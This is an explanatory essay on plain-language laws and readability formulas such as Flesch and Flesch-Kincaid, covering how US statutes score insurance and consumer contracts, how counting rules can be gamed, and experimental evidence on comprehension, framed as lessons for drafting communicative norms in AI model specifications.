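# Lessons from plain-language regulation for writing communicative norms into model specifications

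## How a rule can ask for clear writing

Plain-language regulation uses law to make documents such as insurance policies, leases, loan agreements, ballots and court forms understandable to the people who have to read them. Complaints about legal writing go back centuries, but the modern laws began to multiply in the 1970s, when American lawmakers set out to protect consumers who were signing standard contracts they could neither negotiate nor understand. *The Rise of Plain Language Laws* (Blasie, 2022) made the first nationwide count and found 776 such laws across every state, the District of Columbia and the federal government.

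Companies that build AI language models now write similar rules. A model specification is a developer's published document that states how its AI models should behave. It can include communicative norms, which are rules or ideals about how something is said, such as being clear, concise, and direct. Drafting these norms poses much the same problem as drafting a plain-language law, although a company instead of a legislature sets the rule and a machine does the writing.

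An authority that wants clear writing from others cannot read every text that results, so it has to tell writers in advance what counts as clear and tell checkers what to look for. This is hard because clarity depends on the reader as much as on the text. The Plain Language Association International, a professional body, calls a text plain if the intended audience can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. An official who has only the document can't observe any of that, though she can measure the length of the sentences. Much of plain-language law consists of either choosing a measurable proxy for clarity, such as sentence length, or leaving the matter to somebody's judgment.

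### What American laws require

Blasie sorted the laws by what they demand of a drafter. Some demand a score. A drafter meets an objective standard by reaching a stated score on a readability formula, an equation that estimates how hard a text is from counts of words, sentences and syllables. Arizona, for example, requires life and disability insurance policies to score at least 40 on the Flesch reading ease test, where 100 is the easy end of the scale. (Blasie's own name for this kind is "readability standard". The word "objective" appears in slides by Brenda Cude, a consumer representative to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, or NAIC, which Bach, Cude and colleagues (2025) reprinted in *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy*.)

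A features standard is a checklist of writing or layout rules. Oregon's law on consumer contracts calls for the present tense, the active voice, simple sentences and frequent section headings. A descriptive standard states the ideal and leaves its application to judgment. In Minnesota, the disclosure statement of a continuing care facility must be "understandable by a person of average intelligence and education." Hybrid standards combine a readability formula with a checklist. An Arizona car insurance policy must score 40 on the formula and place each exclusion in the section it applies to. Connecticut lets consumer contracts satisfy either the formula or the checklist.

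Some legislatures delegate the writing of plain-language standards. South Carolina's legislature told the state insurance director to create them after consulting the education department and other agencies. Blasie calls such statutes "authorizing laws" and counts them separately because they set no standards themselves.

| Kind of law | State insurance laws | All US plain-language laws |
|---|---|---|
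| Descriptive | 91 (42.9%) | 696 (79.8%) |
| Objective | 57 (26.9%) | 71 (8.1%) |
| Hybrid | 42 (19.8%) | 48 (5.5%) |
| Features | 8 (3.8%) | 41 (4.7%) |
| Authorizing | 14 (6.6%) | 16 (1.8%) |

The right-hand column counts some laws more than once because they cover more than one kind of document. The totals have also grown. In *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, Blasie (2024) counted 240 insurance laws, up from the 212 in the table. Any count also depends on how one defines readability. Blasie left out laws that regulate only legibility, such as type size, whereas NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state chart, includes an Alaska statute on the typeface and overall appearance of health policies.

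Across all documents, four laws in five simply name the ideal, but in insurance 99 of the 212 laws use a readability formula, alone or with a checklist. Part of the reason may be imitation, since the NAIC proposed a model law with a minimum score in 1978 and states could copy it. Another part may be that a score helps officials who have many policies to review. In Connecticut the insurance commissioner has to approve policies as meeting the readability requirements, and in North Carolina the commissioner has to reject those that fail.

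None of these categories involves asking a reader. Earlier scholars wrote of "subjective" standards, which depend on how a reader reacts to a document, but Blasie dropped the term because he found it quite uncertain whether a reader's actual reaction would be examined under any of the laws. Thirty-two of the laws do describe the reader they have in mind: the general public, a layperson, a farmer with average experience of the industry. Describing a reader takes much less work than running a reader test, in which people from the intended audience must find, understand or use what a text says.

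Blasie thinks features standards and descriptive standards differ mainly in who has discretion. Under a features standard, lawmakers choose which features matter and put them in a checklist, which the drafter must follow even where an item makes the text harder to understand. Under a descriptive standard, the drafter chooses, with little guidance. It is not known whether the two kinds of standard produce different documents. Blasie found no research on whether a contract that satisfies a typical checklist would also count as "plain" under a descriptive law, or whether drafters working under a descriptive law end up applying the checklist anyway.

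### Rules and standards

An older distinction in legal theory divides this list differently and uses the word "standard" in a narrower sense. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates legal commands by when they get their content. A rule has its content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which a driver can check against the speedometer. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a judge or an official decides whether the driver's speed was reasonable. A pass mark of 40 and most checklist items are therefore rules, while "plain language" with no further definition is a standard.

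According to Kaplow, a rule typically takes more work to create, while a standard tends to take more work to interpret and apply, both for the person deciding what to do and for the official judging it later. Plain-language laws fit this pattern. A legislature that requires a readability score has to choose a formula and set a pass mark, and some of the laws in Blasie's survey also explain how to count contractions and numerals. Anyone with the text can then work out the result. It is easier to write a statute that just requires "plain English", but then nobody can be sure how a court will interpret the phrase, and Blasie expects that the parties to a lawsuit would likely have to hire experts to argue the point.

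A rule is therefore worth writing when there are many texts to check, because the authority writes it once and saves a little work on every text afterwards. Yet outside insurance, rules don't dominate the field, even though it consists largely of mass-produced forms. A plausible explanation is that legislators have to write the law but somebody else has to apply it.

Kaplow's second point is that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule's content than it would reflect a standard that acquires its content later. National insurance templates are an example. Many insurers take their policies from an industry organization, which drafts one text for use across the country. Blasie observes that such a text has to satisfy the strictest state in which insurers want to use it. With pass marks of 40, 45 and 50,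 the drafters can tell which state that is and test the template before printing it. If every state required only clear and coherent language, they would have to guess which state was strictest and whether the template would pass there.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) again separates how detailed a command is from when its details are settled. A rule can be crude or elaborate. For certain prepaid funeral contracts, Texas sets a minimum Flesch score, a maximum school grade level, a maximum average sentence length of nineteen words and a limit of 21 percent on sentences in the passive voice. A checklist can also contain standards. New Jersey's list of faults in a consumer contract includes sentences "of greater length than necessary," so someone must still decide how much length was necessary.

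A rule whose content is fixed early will not fit every case. It will prohibit some clear texts, such as a long sentence that lists six items in order, and allow some unclear ones, such as a series of short sentences in a confusing order. Lawyers call the rule overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. More detail can reduce both errors, but it makes the rule harder to write and learn.

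### Goodhart's law

This kind of misfit exists from the day the rule takes effect. A second problem, which economists call Goodhart's law after Charles Goodhart, develops only once people have a reason to care about the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original version, in which an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The paper applies the idea to any system that people use a metric to improve, where pushing the metric past a certain point does no good or does harm.

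The more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart is unlikely to have believed that every target ruins its measure. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* recalls that he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. The more careful version leaves open how much a given proxy will weaken, and under how much pressure.

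Sentence length can become a worse guide to clarity once a law rewards short sentences. When nobody scores contracts, drafters who take trouble over their readers tend to write shorter sentences, and they also tend to explain their terms, put the clauses in a sensible order and cut what no one needs. Sentence length then predicts clarity fairly well, even if shortness itself contributes only a little to it. Under the law, a drafter can improve the score by replacing a semicolon with a period, which turns one sentence of forty words into two of twenty, and leaving everything else alone. Short sentences are then a weaker sign that the drafter took care over the rest of the contract. Blasie complains that drafters can use hyphens and punctuation to shift their scores under the formulas in American statutes, with no meaningful effect on the reader. This is called gaming, which means raising the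 measured score without improving, or while harming, the quality it stands for.

A proxy can also mislead people who are trying in good faith to write clearly. Bach and colleagues reprinted slides that include a before-and-after example from a homeowners policy. The original passage excludes certain losses regardless of any other cause "contributing concurrently or in any sequence to the loss," and scores 45 on the Flesch test. The rewritten passage is much easier to read and scores 61, but it mentions only other factors that contribute "at the same time or after," which leaves out a cause that came earlier. The rewrite changed what the policy covers, and counting syllables can't detect that change.

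Counting also misses kinds of difficulty that can occur even when every sentence is short. The same collection includes a review of a 91-page California homeowners policy that defines "dwelling" on page 16 and replaces that definition on page 82, with no page reference to connect the two.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the law is enforced. Some American plain-language laws carry damages or let a regulator keep a policy off the market. Others have no penalty, or do not make clear whether anyone can enforce them, and Blasie found little evidence that drafters comply. Without pressure to comply, readability scores stay about as informative as they were, but contracts also stay about as hard to read. Minnesota's law on agricultural contracts falls in between. It requires the state's commissioner of agriculture to consider a readability score together with several features of the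 writing, but sets no minimum score. Drafters therefore gain less from improving the score alone, but an official has to weigh the evidence, which is the work a minimum score was supposed to avoid.

### The AI counterparts

In AI development, the model specification takes the place of the statute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target to train toward and evaluate against, and compares its role to that of a written constitution together with case law.

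Publishing a specification does not by itself change how a model writes. One method that does is training from human preferences. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they picked. This training plays the role that enforcement plays in regulation. Because people cannot compare every answer, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use its scores to train another model. The reward model learns from people's choices rather than from the text of the specification, much as an inspector might learn the job from past decisions without reading the statute.

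A model grader is a language model that judges another model's answers. Developers can give it a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading answers. The grader then works much like an inspector using the checklist in a features standard.

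## Readability formulas become law, 1948 to the 1990s

Most American readability laws use an equation from Rudolf Flesch's *A new readability yardstick* (1948). Flesch began work on it in the early 1940s and earned a doctorate at Columbia University for the research. Older formulas compared the words in a text with a list of familiar ones. He got nowhere with them on adult reading matter, so he measured the length of words instead:

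Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Scores usually run from 0 (practically unreadable) to 100 (extremely easy). Longer sentences and longer words lower the score.

Flesch derived the constants in his formula from data on schoolchildren's reading, which included no contracts. He used the McCall-Crabbs reading lessons, a published set of short passages with comprehension questions, and looked for the combination of sentence length and word length that best predicted the school grade at which children could answer three-quarters of the questions.

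Flesch intended the formula for writers. In *How to Write Plain English*, he advised people with no special talent for writing to score a draft, shorten its words and sentences, and repeat until they got the score they wanted. He thought this worked because readers hold the parts of a sentence in mind until they reach a major punctuation mark, so a longer sentence gives them more to hold at once. Long words require similar work because each prefix and suffix adds something to interpret. His first formula counted prefixes and suffixes, but he switched to syllables because they were easier to count and gave about the same results.

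Flesch also published scores for familiar texts. Comics scored 92, *Reader's Digest* 65, *Time* 52, the *New York Times* 39 and the *Harvard Law Review* 32. A standard car insurance policy scored 10. He put the minimum for plain English at 60, which a writer can reach by averaging about 20 words per sentence and about one and a half syllables per word. He told writers to "sprinkle periods" over a text to raise its score.

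### The Navy's grade level

The armed forces' technical manuals were too hard for the people who used them, and one Air Force study had traced costly errors to difficult instructions. The Air Force required the narrative sections of the manuals for one aircraft, the C-5A, to score at or below a tenth-grade level on a readability formula. For the Navy, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) recalculated three existing formulas, including Flesch's, from tests on sailors.

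They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, which assigned each person a school grade level. The same people then read passages from Navy training manuals in which every fifth word was missing, and tried to fill in the blanks. There were 18 passages, and each person got nine. A passage counted as ninth-grade material if half of those who read at a ninth-grade level filled in at least 35 percent of its blanks correctly. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for finding the equation that best fits a set of data, to predict the grade of a passage from its sentence length and word length:

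Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the same counts as reading ease, but its scale is reversed, so a lower number means an easier text.

Kincaid and colleagues described the new formulas as "specifically for Navy use." Even on the 18 passages used to derive the equation, its results differ from the tested grade levels by about two grades on average. The equation gives grade 11.8 for a passage about the construction of rope that tested at 16.1, and grade 9.3 for a passage on when to salute that tested at 5.8.

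Kincaid and colleagues also knew how easily a writer could manipulate the result. Someone revising a text to suit a formula can simply cut its sentences in two, whereas word length is much harder to change mechanically. Two recent military formulas had left out sentence length, but they kept it because it improved their predictions. In one variant of Flesch's formula, it raised the share of variation explained from 41.6 to 57.6 percent. That made it useful to a Navy editor trying to find the hardest manuals, but the risk of manipulation is greater when the person revising a text also has to make it pass the test.

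### Scoring a loan clause

In January 1975, a month before the Navy report, Citibank began using rewritten forms for consumer loans. Its old forms followed the pattern of commercial contracts, which try to foresee every contingency. The bank hired the design firm Siegel & Gale to produce something a borrower could follow. Moukad (1980), in *New York's Plain English Law*, quotes a clause before and after the change. The new version is:

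"I'll be in default if I don't pay an installment on time."

It has one sentence and 12 words. "Default" has two syllables, "installment" has three and the other ten words have one each, which makes 15. The calculation for reading ease is then:

1. Sentence length: 12 ÷ 1 = 12, and 12 × 1.015 = 12.18.
2. Word length: 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25, and 1.25 × 84.6 = 105.75.
3. Score: 206.835 − 12.18 − 105.75 = 88.9.

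The grade level is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59 = 3.8, so the equation predicts that a child near the end of third grade could understand the text.

The old clause is a single sentence of 184 words and 299 syllables. Its reading ease is −117.4 and its grade level is 75.3, both far outside the range of the scales. Sentence length accounts for about 175 of the 206 points of reading ease between the two versions. But the old clause covered much more. It let the bank demand the whole debt if the borrower died, became insolvent or faced a bankruptcy petition, if a court seized the borrower's deposits, or if the bank merely felt insecure. The new sentence mentions only a late payment. Citibank had found that it could drop many protective clauses because it rarely or never used them. Much of the improvement therefore came from a business decision to give up rights, and a drafter without the authority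 to make that decision could not have matched it.

### New York's law without a formula

Citibank's forms persuaded New York's legislators that a bank could simplify its contracts and still enforce them. In 1977 they passed the first state law requiring plain language in consumer contracts generally. It took effect in November 1978 and is often called the Sullivan Law, after its sponsor, Assemblyman Peter Sullivan. The law requires residential leases and consumer contracts to be "written in a clear and coherent manner" in words that people commonly use, and to have suitable divisions and captions, but it doesn't set a readability score they must meet.

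Lawyers' associations complained that nobody could tell what New York's plain-language law required. According to Moukad, the legislature deliberately chose a broad standard so that courts could apply it to the facts of each case. Limits on syllables or sentence length might also have required an agency to approve forms, and New York had none for contracts in general. She illustrates the problems with precise rules using the federal Truth in Lending Act, which prescribes particular terms and disclosures for consumer credit. Lenders complained about the number of regulations and about lawsuits over minor infractions, while consumers found the full disclosures more confusing than helpful. A precise plain-language law would have had to cover many more kinds of contract than that act.

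The legislature responded to the uncertainty by limiting businesses' liability for mistakes. A consumer can recover actual damages plus $50, class actions are capped at $10,000, and a business that tries in good faith to comply owes no penalty. The contract remains enforceable either way. Supporters of the law objected that these limits gave consumers little reason to sue. Judges found no violation in the first two cases.

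Businesses rewrote their forms anyway. A survey of more than two hundred firms, reported in March 1979, about four months after the law took effect, found that 75 percent had revised their documents or were doing so. The share ranged from 97 percent among savings banks to 36 percent among real estate firms. Most would not have done it without the law, so a vague standard with weak penalties can get companies to act, at least when it is new and their lawyers are paying attention. The survey is much weaker evidence that the forms became clearer, since it questioned the firms and not their customers. Moukad reports that most of the firms revised chiefly to comply, and put compliance and self-protection ahead of simplification.

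### The insurance commissioners' pass mark

By contrast, the NAIC's 1978 model act for insurance set a minimum Flesch score of 40, and many states adopted it with little change. West Virginia Code's *Minimum policy language simplification standards* requires a score of 40 on the Flesch test or an equivalent score on a comparable test. Oklahoma Statutes' *Requirement to be included in life, accident and health insurance policies* (2022) has almost the same wording and applies to policies issued since January 1992. Maine Revised Statutes' *Minimum policy language simplification standards*, which dates from 1979, also has almost the same wording but raises the minimum to 50.

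A score of 40 is far better than the 10 that Flesch found for a car policy, but it is 20 points below his minimum for plain English. It is about level with the *New York Times* of his day, in the range he considered easy for college students. A policy whose words average one and a half syllables can pass with sentences that average 39 words.

Formulas suited the way states already regulated insurance. An insurer often has to file a policy form with the state before selling it, so the state needs a test it can apply before any customer disputes the policy. The insurer can run the same test while drafting, revise the form if it fails, and have an officer certify the result. New York, for example, sets a minimum score of 45 in its insurance law for policies submitted to the insurance superintendent, but it never put a score into its contract law, which courts apply after a dispute arises.

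The results were less repeatable than the three decimal places suggest, at least when people did the counting. Kincaid and colleagues cite a study in which repeated scorings of the same material correlated at only .79 for Flesch's formula, compared with .99 for a formula that a modified typewriter could calculate. They blamed the difficult arithmetic. Computers removed that problem, and the Texas Department of Insurance's *Adoption of Flesch Reading Ease Test* (1992) expressly allowed insurers to use software.

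### How Florida and Minnesota count

Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023), section 627.4145, covers policy forms filed since October 1983. The first subsection has six conditions, and a policy must meet all of them:

- The text scores at least 45 on the Flesch test, or reaches an equivalent score on a comparable test that the state's insurance office has approved.
- Layout and spacing separate the paragraphs from each other and from the edge of the paper.
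- Section titles are in boldface or otherwise stand out.
- The policy avoids "unnecessarily long, complicated, or obscure" words, sentences, paragraphs and constructions.
- The style and arrangement give no part of the text undue prominence.
- A policy of more than 3,000 words or three pages has a table of contents or an index.

Only the first and last of these are easy to check. The fourth is a broad standard much like New York's, so in principle the office could reject a policy that scores 45 but is needlessly obscure.

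The second subsection lets the office accept a lower score if that score reflects the policy's readability more accurately, if the type of policy warrants it, or if the score results from wording used to comply with another law. The third requires an officer of the insurer to certify that the policy reaches the minimum score or state that it should qualify for an exception, and the office may ask for more information. A policy in another language passes without being scored if the insurer certifies that it is a translation of a compliant English policy.

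Under the fifth subsection, a contraction or hyphenated word counts as one word. The insurer must score a form of up to 10,000 words in full, but for a longer one it may use two 200-word samples per page, at least 20 printed lines apart. The statute has no other rule on how to choose the samples. The most important provision defines a sentence as any unit of words, with or without a verb, that ends with a period, semicolon or colon, except for headings and captions.

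Flesch counted a semicolon as the end of a sentence only when it closed a full unit of speech. In one of his examples, a list with semicolons between the items counts as a single sentence. Under Florida's looser definition, a drafter can split a long conditional clause into short "sentences" by using semicolons instead of commas.

Minnesota's procedure uses the same equation and sampling rule. Minnesota Statutes' *Flesch scale analysis readability score, procedures* also sets rules for counting syllables. The drafter divides a word as an accepted dictionary does and, if two pronunciations are equally acceptable, may use the one with fewer syllables. To decide whether a contract exceeds 10,000 words, every five printed characters or spaces count as one word.

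Minnesota's definition of a sentence excludes lists, headings and captions, but it is unclear whether the words in a list still count, so even a formula has to be interpreted when a text contains lists. If the words count, a list adds words without adding sentences, and a drafter loses points for a layout that often helps readers. If they don't, a drafter can keep difficult material out of the score by moving it into a list.

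### What a drafter can leave out

In Florida, the readability score excludes a policy's titles, tables, schedules and captions; wording required by law or by a collective bargaining agreement; medical terminology; and every word the policy defines. The 1992 order in Texas has a similar list and adds "legal terms of art." It also exempts endorsements (amendments attached to a policy) of fewer than 150 words.

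These exemptions remove from the score the kinds of words that readers are most likely to find difficult. Suppose a health policy contains the sentence "We will not pay for laparoscopic cholecystectomy" (a common way of removing the gallbladder). The full sentence scores 6. If the drafter excludes the medical terms from the calculation, the remaining words, "We will not pay for," score 117 and raise the average for the whole policy.

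Citibank's old default clause illustrates how Florida's counting rules can affect a longer text, although the statute covers insurance and not loans. The clause has five semicolons and a period, so it counts as six sentences under Florida's definition. If the loan agreement defines the four terms that the clause capitalizes (Bank, Borrower, Collateral and Obligation), the rules exclude nine more words from the count.

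| Text and method of counting | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clause | 12 | 1 | 15 | 88.9 |
| Old clause, as one sentence | 184 | 1 | 299 | −117.4 |
| Old clause, semicolons end sentences | 184 | 6 | 299 | 38.2 |
| Old clause, defined terms also left out | 175 | 6 | 274 | 44.8 |

The old clause's score rises by 162 points without any change to its wording. The clause would pass in a state with a minimum of 40 but fall a fifth of a point short of Florida's.

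There are reasonable arguments for the exemptions. An insurer can't rewrite language that another law prescribes, and some medical terms have no short equivalent. Kincaid and colleagues thought repeated technical words probably made Navy manuals look harder than they were for the technicians who used them. But that argument depends on readers already knowing the vocabulary, and few people who buy a health policy have medical training.

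The exemption for defined words is harder to defend because the drafter decides which words to define. Defining a long word removes it from the count everywhere it appears, while the reader has to find the definition and remember it. A definition can help the reader, but the score improves just as much when the definition is obscure or many pages away. Texas requires the insurer to identify the exempt language and certify that it qualifies, which discourages false claims but still exempts any word the policy defines.

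Florida also lets insurers choose whether to score an endorsement separately or together with the policy it belongs to. An insurer can therefore combine a difficult endorsement with a long, easier policy and report the overall score. Massachusetts prevents this for policies that supplement Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. According to the NAIC, each endorsement to those policies must score at least 50 on its own. Because counting rules differ, states' pass marks are not strictly comparable. A policy that scores 42 in Texas, which excludes legal terms, could score under 40 in a state that counts them.

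### Connecticut's alternative tests

Connecticut's 1979 law on consumer contracts lets businesses choose between nine descriptive tests and eleven measurable ones. The descriptive tests include short sentences, everyday words, active verbs and clear organization, and a contract only has to comply with them "substantially." A business that chooses the measurable tests must meet every one in full. Sentences must average fewer than 22 words and never exceed 50, paragraphs must average fewer than 75 words and never exceed 150, and words must average fewer than 1.55 syllables. The remaining tests cover the names of the parties, type size, captions, margins, spacing and line length.

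The statute does not use Flesch's equation, but a contract exactly at its limits for sentence and word length would score about 53, so those limits are stricter than Connecticut's minimum of 45 for insurance. The cap on individual sentences also catches long sentences that an average can hide. If Citibank's 184-word clause appeared in a contract with thirty ten-word sentences, the average would be under 16 words. The contract would easily meet a limit on average length, even though hardly anyone could follow that clause.

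Connecticut's law also defines a sentence more carefully than Florida's does. A sentence must express a complete thought, contain a subject and a verb, and end with a period. A semicolon can end a sentence only in a list whose items start on new lines and have a number or letter. If any item in the list is not a sentence, the whole list counts as part of the sentence that introduces it. These rules close the loophole in Florida's definition, but they require a page of instructions and a person to judge whether a thought is complete.

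The two sets of tests also differ in whether good faith excuses a mistake. A business that breaks the law owes the consumer $100, plus up to $100 in attorney's fees at the court's discretion. It can avoid both if it tried in good faith to meet the descriptive tests, but the statute has no such defense for the measurable ones. A drafter who uses the measurable tests can find out before the contract is signed whether it passes, but a near miss counts as a failure. Since a contract only has to satisfy one set, though, a business whose sentences average 23 words can still argue under the descriptive tests that they are short.

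### Texas and Microsoft Word

Texas later applied the Navy's grade-level formula to consumer credit. Lenders can use model contracts written by the state. If they write their own, the Texas Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner, or OCCC, checks the contract's grade level. The maximum is grade 8 or 9 for two classes of consumer loan, 10 for a second mortgage and 11 for a car bought in installments.

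The Texas Administrative Code's *Non-Standard Contract Filing Procedures*, in a version that applied to car contracts until November 2024, required the lender to submit the contract as a Microsoft Word file and required the score to come from Word's readability statistics. It had no rules of its own for counting words, sentences or syllables. The OCCC's filing instructions still require a Word copy for the readability score. The lender and the regulator get the same number if they use the same version of Word, which avoids disputes about how to count. But Microsoft's programmers decide what counts as a sentence, so a software update could change which contracts pass without any change in the law.

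Along with the score, a company officer had to certify that "the contract can be easily understood by the average consumer," but the rule did not require anyone to check this with consumers.

Lawyers for the car finance industry objected that the limit was too low for the subject. Hudson Cook's *Here Come the Readability Police*, a law firm's commentary on the 2015 rules, called it unreasonable to demand eleventh-grade prose in a contract that sets out the parties' rights in a deal worth tens of thousands of dollars. The firm doubted that a drafter could explain the price, the financing and the lender's claim on the car at that level. The objection has some force, because a formula doesn't account for how complicated a transaction is. But borrowers who read at an eleventh-grade level have to sign the contract even if it is written above that level.

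### What is still in force

Most of these laws have survived. According to the NAIC's June 2025 review, 38 states and the District of Columbia set a minimum readability score or a maximum grade level for at least some kinds of insurance. The usual minimum score is still 40. Florida, Connecticut, Michigan and New York require 45, while Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts and North Carolina are among those that require 50. Nine states have no provision: Alabama, Idaho, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Utah and Washington. California asks insurers to report the Flesch score of individual disability policies but sets no minimum.

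Regulators are still adding readability requirements. Since October 2025, Colorado has required credit life and credit disability policies, which repay a loan if the borrower dies or can't work, to score at least 50 and stay at or below a tenth-grade level. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* reported that some officials and consumer advocates think existing state standards are too lenient, because policies can meet them and still be well beyond what most consumers understand.

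New York General Obligations Law's *Requirements for use of plain language in consumer transactions* still sets no readability score for contracts. It keeps its 1970s wording and its $50 penalty, which is worth much less after inflation. The main change is that the law now covers contracts worth up to $250,000, instead of $50,000.

Government offices also apply the formulas to their own writing. Oregon's Department of Administrative Services has a tenth-grade standard and tells staff to check a document with Word's readability statistics or to paste the text into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and ask for the Flesch score and grade level. Word calculates its score by counting, but a language model can produce a plausible score without doing so, so the two methods may disagree about whether a document meets the standard.

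## Experiments on whether the formulas track understanding, 1979 to 2026

A law that sets a minimum readability score depends on two claims: that texts with better scores are usually easier to understand, and that changing a text to improve its score makes it easier to understand. The first can be true while the second is false, because the texts with better scores may be easier for reasons the formula doesn't measure.

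Only the first claim has to be true for an official to find the worst policies in a large pile. The second also has to be true if a legislature sets a pass mark, because insurers will revise their policies until they pass.

### How well scores predict difficulty

Flesch and the Navy researchers fitted their equations to the results of reading tests, so the scores probably predicted difficulty fairly well for the passages in those tests. The evidence from other texts is mixed. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) cites a 1976 review of 65 studies by the leading readability researcher George Klare. In 39 of them, the formulas' estimates agreed with how well or how fast people read. Among the studies that measured comprehension rather than speed, only half found agreement, and Klare thought journals were more likely to report positive results than negative. In one study,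 171 naval cadets rated nine sets of test instructions and tended to find the ones with better Flesch scores less understandable.

The strongest correlations come from comparing very different texts. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, describe a 1966 study in which features of the text accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation in students' results. When other researchers repeated it with only seventh graders and texts suitable for seventh grade, the figure fell to between 20 and 40 percent. An insurance regulator has to compare one policy with another, which is harder than separating a first-grade primer from a physics textbook.

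Anderson and Davison also objected that researchers had averaged results across whole school grades, which hides the differences between individual readers. They guessed that the best formulas might explain about 10 percent of the variation in individual scores, although nobody had done that analysis.

### Rewritten passages for Navy recruits

The Navy ran the most direct test of the second claim seven years after it published its grade-level formula. It had about 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised about 400,000 a year. That was far too many to test on sailors, so a formula that writers could rely on would have been very useful.

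Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, took eight passages from a standard reading test and made three new versions of each. The first replaced words missing from lists of common words, which changed 26 percent of the content words. The second broke the text into simple sentences with no more than two phrases each. The third did both. Duffy and U'Ren followed ordinary advice on readable writing and did not write to the formula, so the experiment tests the effect of revising a text in good faith.

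| Version of the passages | Words per sentence | Grade level | Correlation with correct answers, questions seen first | Correlation with correct answers, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −.70 | −.57 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −.20 | −.07 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −.65 | −.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −.77 | −.84 |

The full rewrite lowered the grade level by six years but barely improved comprehension. In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before each passage, so they read much as a technician does when looking up a fact in a manual. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0 to 63.3 percent. Simpler sentences did not help, and the weaker readers did slightly worse on the fully simplified passages than on the originals.

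Klare had argued that a rewrite may have no effect if readers have plenty of time, so the second experiment put 571 recruits under time pressure. Simpler words raised the weaker readers' results from 26.0 to 30.7 percent, but simpler sentences again had no effect. In the third, 124 recruits filled in missing words, the task the Navy had used to derive its formula. The full rewrite changed their results by 1.5 percentage points. Random assignment produced unequal groups in both experiments, but Duffy and U'Ren reached the same conclusions after adjusting for the recruits' reading ability.

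Only the fourth experiment found a gain large enough to matter in practice. In it, 244 recruits answered from memory, without having seen the questions first. Simpler words raised the weaker readers' scores by 13 percent, while stronger readers gained almost nothing. Yet simpler words improved the formula's grade level by only 1.4, the least of the three revisions. Simpler sentences improved it by 4.2 but had no statistically significant effect on what people understood.

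To check whether the questions were too crude to detect differences between texts, Duffy and U'Ren compared the eight passages within each version. Except in the version with simpler words, passages with a higher grade level got fewer correct answers, which is why the correlations in the table are negative. Each correlation rests on only eight passages, so the values are rough. Still, with the same readers and questions, the formula could pick out the harder passages but could not predict the effect of rewriting them. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that simple words and sentences are only signs of a conscientious writer, who also organizes the material well and gives examples.

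The passages were ordinary prose at about an eleventh-grade level, and most legal documents are harder to read. Duffy and U'Ren accepted that simplification could help where readers don't know much of the vocabulary or the sentences are extremely complex. Citibank's old 184-word default clause may well be such a case.

### What a split sentence loses

Some of the Navy rewrites also lost information. One passage describes Spanish soldiers slipping out of a city at night along a causeway, toward safety on the opposite shore. The version with simpler words calls the causeway a "highway," a more familiar word for a different thing. In the original, the soldiers congratulate themselves on their escape. The version with simpler sentences puts the congratulations in one sentence and the escape in the next, so the reader has to work out that the escape was the reason for the congratulations.

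A drafter who cares only about the score can remove such links on purpose. Suppose an insurer writes to a customer:

"We cancelled your policy because you did not pay the premium due in March."

The sentence has 14 words and 20 syllables. The drafter then replaces "because" with a period:

"We cancelled your policy. You did not pay the premium due in March."

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading ease | Grade level |
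|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "because" | 14 | 1 | 20 | 71.8 | 6.7 |
| Split | 13 | 2 | 18 | 83.1 | 3.3 |

The edit takes a few seconds and halves the grade level. The formula counts "because" only as a two-syllable word that lengthens the sentence, so the score doesn't reflect that the customer no longer knows why the insurer cancelled her policy. She may guess correctly that the missed payment was the reason, or she may think the cancelled policy and the unpaid bill are separate problems. The difference matters if she did pay, because she could then refute the insurer's whole case with a bank statement.

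Schoolbook publishers made the same kind of edit. Bruce and colleagues quote a passage from a reading series in which a tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part." The adapted version ends the sentence at "wounds" and continues, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." The change raises the reading ease score from 76.8 to 92.4 and lowers the grade level from 8.3 to 3.3, but a child now has to infer that growing bark is how the tree heals.

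Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. They concluded that splitting sentences and swapping words sometimes made a text harder, and that the best adaptations came from people who worked as conscientious writers and ignored target scores. They based these conclusions on their own analysis of the texts, without testing readers, and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

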